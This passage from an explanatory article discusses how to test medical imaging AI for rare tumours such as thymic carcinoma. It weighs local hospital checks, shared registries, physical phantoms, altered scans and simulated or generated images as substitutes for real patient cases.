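Basar and colleagues had the same problem with a more common condition. Their four hospitals had 0, 17, 1 and 3 patients with a visible pneumothorax, so the researchers describe their comparisons between hospitals as exploratory. Sanayei and colleagues also accept that a small local set can't replace a larger external test.

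It makes more sense to use a shared collection to measure sensitivity for the rare cancer and have each hospital check the cut-off, the false alarms and the common tumours on its own scanners. With 250 tumour-free scans, a hospital can measure a specificity of 95% to within about three percentage points. It can then estimate the PPV from its own specificity, the sensitivity measured on the shared collection and the local prevalence. If the model finds a smaller share of the common tumours locally than in the shared test, the shared result probably overstates its sensitivity for the rare cancer at that hospital too.

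Hospitals can also pool what they learn after deploying a model. Awais and Rehman propose that each hospital keep a performance profile for every AI tool, broken down by scanner, protocol and patient group. They also point to Assess-AI, an American College of Radiology registry that monitors how imaging AI performs in practice. If 50 hospitals of the size described above recorded every thymoma with a usable scan, they would collect 26 to 52 cases a year. The hospitals would need to link the scans to later diagnoses, because comparing the model with the radiologist's report can't reveal a tumour that both missed.

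## Can phantoms or synthetic images replace new scans?

Even 50 hospitals would collect few thymomas a year, so testers have good reason to look for a substitute. They can scan a phantom (a manufactured object), alter scans they already hold, or generate images of patients who don't exist. These methods can show how a change of scanner affects a model, often without recruiting any hospitals. But none of them adds real patients with the rare tumour, which is usually what the test set lacks.

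### Physical phantoms

A phantom is an object built to look like part of the body on a scan. Its anatomy never changes, so a consistent difference between two machines' images of it must come from the machines or their settings. Testers can also take as many CT scans of it as they like without exposing a patient to radiation.

*A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (Amirian, Bach and colleagues, 2025) describes 649 scans of a phantom, taken on 13 CT scanners from four manufacturers at eight Swiss institutions. The phantom is a copy of a real person's CT scan, printed on paper with iodine ink. Its liver contains two cysts, a metastasis from colon cancer, a haemangioma (a benign growth of blood vessels) and two areas of normal tissue. Each machine scanned it ten times at each of five radiation doses, except for one missed scan.

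The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the four kinds of tissue apart, and tested them on a scanner that they had left out of the training. The classifiers worked from three different descriptions of the image:

| Description of the image | Accuracy after training on 1 other scanner | Accuracy after training on 12 other scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Standard measurements such as texture (radiomics) | 92.0% | 98.6% |
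| Features from a small neural network | 94.9% | 99.8% |
| Features from SwinUNETR, a larger network | 81.9% | 98.5% |

When the training data included every scanner, the SwinUNETR classifier reached 99.8%, so leaving the test scanner out of training lowered its score by only 1.3 points. Yet when the researchers plotted the images' features, the images formed separate clusters by manufacturer. A visible difference between two scanners' images therefore doesn't prove that a model will fail on one of them.

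These high scores are weak evidence of how well the classifiers would work on patients. Amirian and colleagues acknowledge that the task was too easy. They also used nearly the same settings on every machine and converted the images to a common voxel size, which removed some of the differences found between hospitals. The training and test images showed the same 60 spots in the phantom, so only the machine was new in testing. With real patients, the classifiers would also have to recognise metastases that were not in their training images.

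Phantoms are better for showing how the effect of a setting, such as dose, differs between scanners. The researchers compared low-dose images with images from the same machine at the highest dose, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. At the lowest dose, the score was 0.90 on one Siemens scanner but 0.48 on one Philips scanner. To detect this difference with patients, testers would need scans of comparable people at both doses on both machines.

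Testers could print a paper phantom from the scan of a patient with thymic carcinoma and scan it at 13 hospitals. This would show whether a model that finds the tumour on one machine misses it on another. But the 13 scans would still show a single tumour, so testers would learn almost nothing about the model's sensitivity for that cancer. The chest is also harder to copy than the liver, because paper is denser than air-filled lung.

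Healthy volunteers can serve the same purpose as phantoms. Buchert, Suppa and colleagues (2025), in *Easy-to-use and easy-to-interpret quality control*, warn that physical phantoms may not predict how consistently software measures brain structures such as the hippocampus. They used scans of one healthy man, taken on 116 MRI scanners at 96 sites over 32 months. Two properties that testers can easily record, the width of the imaged area and the contrast relative to noise, identified with about 80% accuracy which settings gave inconsistent measurements.

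It takes more than one volunteer to show whether a scanner affects everyone in the same way. *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation* describes scans of 20 healthy people, each scanned on six MRI machines. Scans like these can show whether a tumour model raises more false alarms on one machine than on another, but testing whether it misses more cancers requires patients like the 210 with prostate scans from two places in the National Cancer Institute's study.

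### Altering real scans

An altered scan keeps the real tumour and its confirmed diagnosis. If a model finds the tumour in the original scan but misses it after testers add noise, the noise caused the miss, because nothing else changed. *MedMNIST-C* (2024) provides ready-made alterations for 12 image collections and nine types of imaging. These alterations are designed to imitate faults that occur when machines acquire and process images.

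It is harder to know whether a model's performance loss on altered scans predicts its loss at a real hospital. For non-medical images, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) found that models' performance on artificially degraded images correlated very strongly with their performance on images taken in real adverse conditions. But *SURE-VQA* (2024) tested a model that answers questions about medical images, and found that moderate blur, noise and brightness changes hurt it less than realistic changes did. The realistic changes included a new type of question and a new type of imaging, which blur, noise and brightness changes cannot imitate. The gap might be smaller for a change of scanner alone.

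For MRI, testers can calculate the effect of some settings instead of adding arbitrary noise. Posselt, Avci and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation of acquisition shifts*, did this with 20 brain scans from a public collection of patients with multiple sclerosis. In the type of scan they used, the signal from a tissue is

signal = ρ × [1 − 2e^(−TI/T1) + e^(−(TR − TE_last)/T1)] × e^(−TE/T2)

Here ρ is the density of hydrogen nuclei in the tissue, and T1 and T2 describe how quickly its signal recovers and fades. The other terms are scan timings. The echo time, TE, and the inversion time, TI, affect contrast most.

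The method first estimates how much of each tissue a voxel contains. It then recalculates the voxel's brightness for the new timings and adds back the fine texture of the original scan. Posselt and colleagues made 49 versions of the scans by combining seven echo times with seven inversion times, and ran two lesion-outlining models on them. Both models did worse at short echo times, where lesions stand out less from the surrounding white matter.

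To check the simulation, the researchers scanned ten healthy volunteers with five combinations of timings. The simulated brightness of white matter differed from the real brightness by up to 19%. Much of this error seems to come from the method's estimate of white matter's T2, which was 69 milliseconds on average, while direct measurement gave 94. When TE rises from 112 to 150 milliseconds, that mistake alone makes the simulated white matter about 14% too dark.

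A rare tumour could cause larger errors if nobody has measured its T1 and T2 well. The volunteers had no lesions, so the comparison didn't test the tissue that the models have to find. Posselt and colleagues consider the method useful for comparing the effects of different settings, but regard its predictions of a model's actual score as uncertain.

Testers can also imitate a machine that has never scanned the tumour. *Simulated diagnostic performance of low-field MRI* degraded ordinary brain scans until their brightness patterns resembled those of a portable scanner with a much weaker magnet. Automated detection could still find gliomas, strokes and multiple sclerosis lesions in the degraded images. The researchers propose using such simulations to guide and justify studies with patients.

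*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) offers the most direct comparison with real losses in performance. It used a generative model trained to redraw chest X-rays and mammograms as if they came from another type of scanner, or from a patient of the other recorded sex, while largely preserving the anatomy. It tested classifiers of three designs on the redrawn images. These images predicted performance on real data from the new setting substantially better than conventional alterations did. They captured the direction and relative size of the changes, and their ranking agreed more closely with the real one.

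This is good evidence that testers can use redrawn images to decide which scanner to investigate first. It is weaker evidence that the images give the right sensitivity for any particular scanner. Suppose the redrawn images suggest that a model loses 4 points of sensitivity on one scanner and 8 on another, while the real losses are 8 and 16. The order and relative size of the losses are right, but a hospital that accepts losses of up to 10 points would wrongly approve the model for the second scanner.

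Such a generator also can't imitate a scanner whose images are missing from its training data. "Largely" preserving the anatomy may not be enough when the tumour is small, because the generator could change the tumour along with the background.

However well they work, alterations don't add patients. Forty-nine versions of three thymic carcinomas still count as three cases.

### Simulated and generated patients

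Researchers at the FDA build artificial patients from knowledge of anatomy and physics. To make *T-SYNTH*, a public set of breast images, Wiedeman, Sarmakeeva and colleagues (2025) started with a digital breast made of fat, glandular tissue, ducts, ligaments and blood vessels. They grew a tumour using equations for its oxygen supply and the stiffness of the tissue around it, which let it spread more easily into soft areas. They then simulated X-rays passing through the breast to a digital copy of a Siemens detector.

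The set has 4,500 images with a tumour and 4,500 without. It covers four breast densities, three tumour densities and tumour diameters of 5, 7 and 9 mm, except that the two densest kinds of breast have no 9 mm tumours. The researchers know the right answer for every voxel because they put the tumours there. They can also change one property and keep the rest fixed, which is impossible with patients.

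Detection models did worse on less dense tumours in these images, as the researchers expected. *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset* (Sizikova and Saharkhiz, 2023) similarly reports that, on an earlier set from the same group, performance fell as breast density rose and improved as the tumour became denser. These trends suggest that the simulators get the basic physics right. But in the T-SYNTH experiment, the researchers trained and tested the models on simulated images, so the scores don't show how a commercial product would perform on women at a real hospital.

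The other approach is to learn from existing images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and can then turn pure noise into a new picture step by step. It can also add a tumour to a healthy scan or remove an existing one. Edits can go wrong if two things usually appear together in the training data. For example, a model told to remove signs of a collapsed lung might also remove the chest drain, and the edited X-ray could no longer be used to test whether a detector relies on the drain. *RadEdit* uses masks to specify which parts of an image may change and which must stay the same.

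Generating realistic images is easier than building a convincing test set from them. In *Expert Validation of Synthetic Cervical Spine Radiographs* (2025), neuroradiologists and spine surgeons saw one real neck X-ray alongside three synthetic ones, and did little better than chance at picking out the real one. But a generator that produced the same realistic neck every time would also pass this test. Large numbers don't guarantee variety either. *A Synthetic Data-Driven Radiology Foundation Model for Pan-tumor Clinical Diagnosis* (2025) describes 30,000 synthetic CT cases made for training, 2,000 for each of 15 lesion types, but the cases of each type shouldn't be counted as 2,000 independent patients.

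Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (*Beyond Fidelity*, 2026) measured variety directly. They reduced each image to a set of numerical features, plotted real and synthetic images together, and calculated how much the areas covered by the two groups overlapped. The overlap was 0.76 for mammograms from a diffusion model and 0.41 for those from an older type of generator, where 1 would be perfect. The diffusion model was trained on Swedish images and the older generator on Vietnamese ones, while the comparison images were American, so the type of generator may not explain the whole difference.

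Good results from training on synthetic images don't show that those images can replace real scans in testing. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) describes models trained only on images from Nano Banana, a general-purpose image generator. On real images, their AUCs were 0.88 for pneumonia, 0.96 for a detached retina and 0.71 for kidney stones, comparable to those of models trained on real images. A model can still learn something useful from flawed training images, and a test on real patients will reveal what it failed to learn. If the test images are flawed, the score itself is wrong, and testers who have no real cases won't notice.

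### Can anyone simulate a tumour that few people have seen?

The main objection to generated test images is that a generator trained on few examples of a tumour can't be relied on to reproduce its variety. Suppose one thymic carcinoma in ten has an unusual form that a detection model always misses, and the model finds all the others. If a generator is trained on three cases, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that none of them has the unusual form. If it then produces 10,000 typical tumours, the detection model will score 100% with a very narrow confidence interval, although its true sensitivity is 90%. With 71 real training cases, the chance that none has the unusual form falls below 0.1%, but testers with that many cases could test the model on them directly.

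A generator might still produce the unusual form by borrowing features from other tumours, but testers could not tell whether the result resembled anything that occurs in patients. Wiedeman and colleagues make the similar point that generative AI can repeat the gaps in its training data just where people most need synthetic images.

One proposal is to simulate images from known anatomy and physics, which takes far fewer examples. This is convincing for the scanner, because X-rays obey the same laws whether the tumour is rare or common. It is less convincing for the tumour, because someone still has to choose its range of sizes, shapes and densities, and how it grows into nearby organs. Breast cancer is common enough that researchers know these things fairly well, but what they know about a very rare cancer comes from the same few patients whose scans are missing from the test set.

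Simulated scans can be too uniform even when the anatomy is well known. Kahaki and colleagues compared 1,000 simulated head CT scans, all based on one digital head with varied arteries, with 1,800 scans of real patients. The simulated scans covered only a narrow part of the brightness range found in the real ones. Equipment may explain some of this difference, since the real scans came from five makes of scanner and had slices from under 0.5 mm to over 10 mm thick.

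Testing on simulated scans can give misleading scores. *Accuracy and Reliability of Automated Gray Matter Segmentation Pathways*, an older study of brain MRI, found that the sensitivity of programs that outline grey matter could be up to five times lower on real scans than tests on simulated ones had suggested.

A simulator needs three checks before testers rely on its scores. First, they can scan a physical phantom on a real machine, simulate the same scan and compare the images. This checks the physics without involving patients. Second, they can compare the simulated tumours with real ones that were not used to build the simulator, to see whether the sizes, edges and brightness cover the same range. Third, they can run several detection models, including some with known weaknesses, on both real and simulated cases to see whether the scores agree. Kahaki and colleagues are still studying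 how their measures of variety relate to models' performance.

The last check is difficult for a rare cancer. If a model finds 90% of simulated tumours, testers need about 35 independent real cases to confirm that figure to within 10 percentage points, and about 138 to confirm it to within five. They could validate the simulator on thymomas instead and assume it works equally well for thymic carcinomas, but it might reproduce thymomas accurately and still misrepresent how carcinomas invade nearby tissue.

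A bad result on simulated tumours needs less validation than a good one. If a model misses most simulated tumours of 1 cm, testers can confirm the problem on a few real tumours of that size. But if it finds them all, testers still don't know whether it would find real ones.
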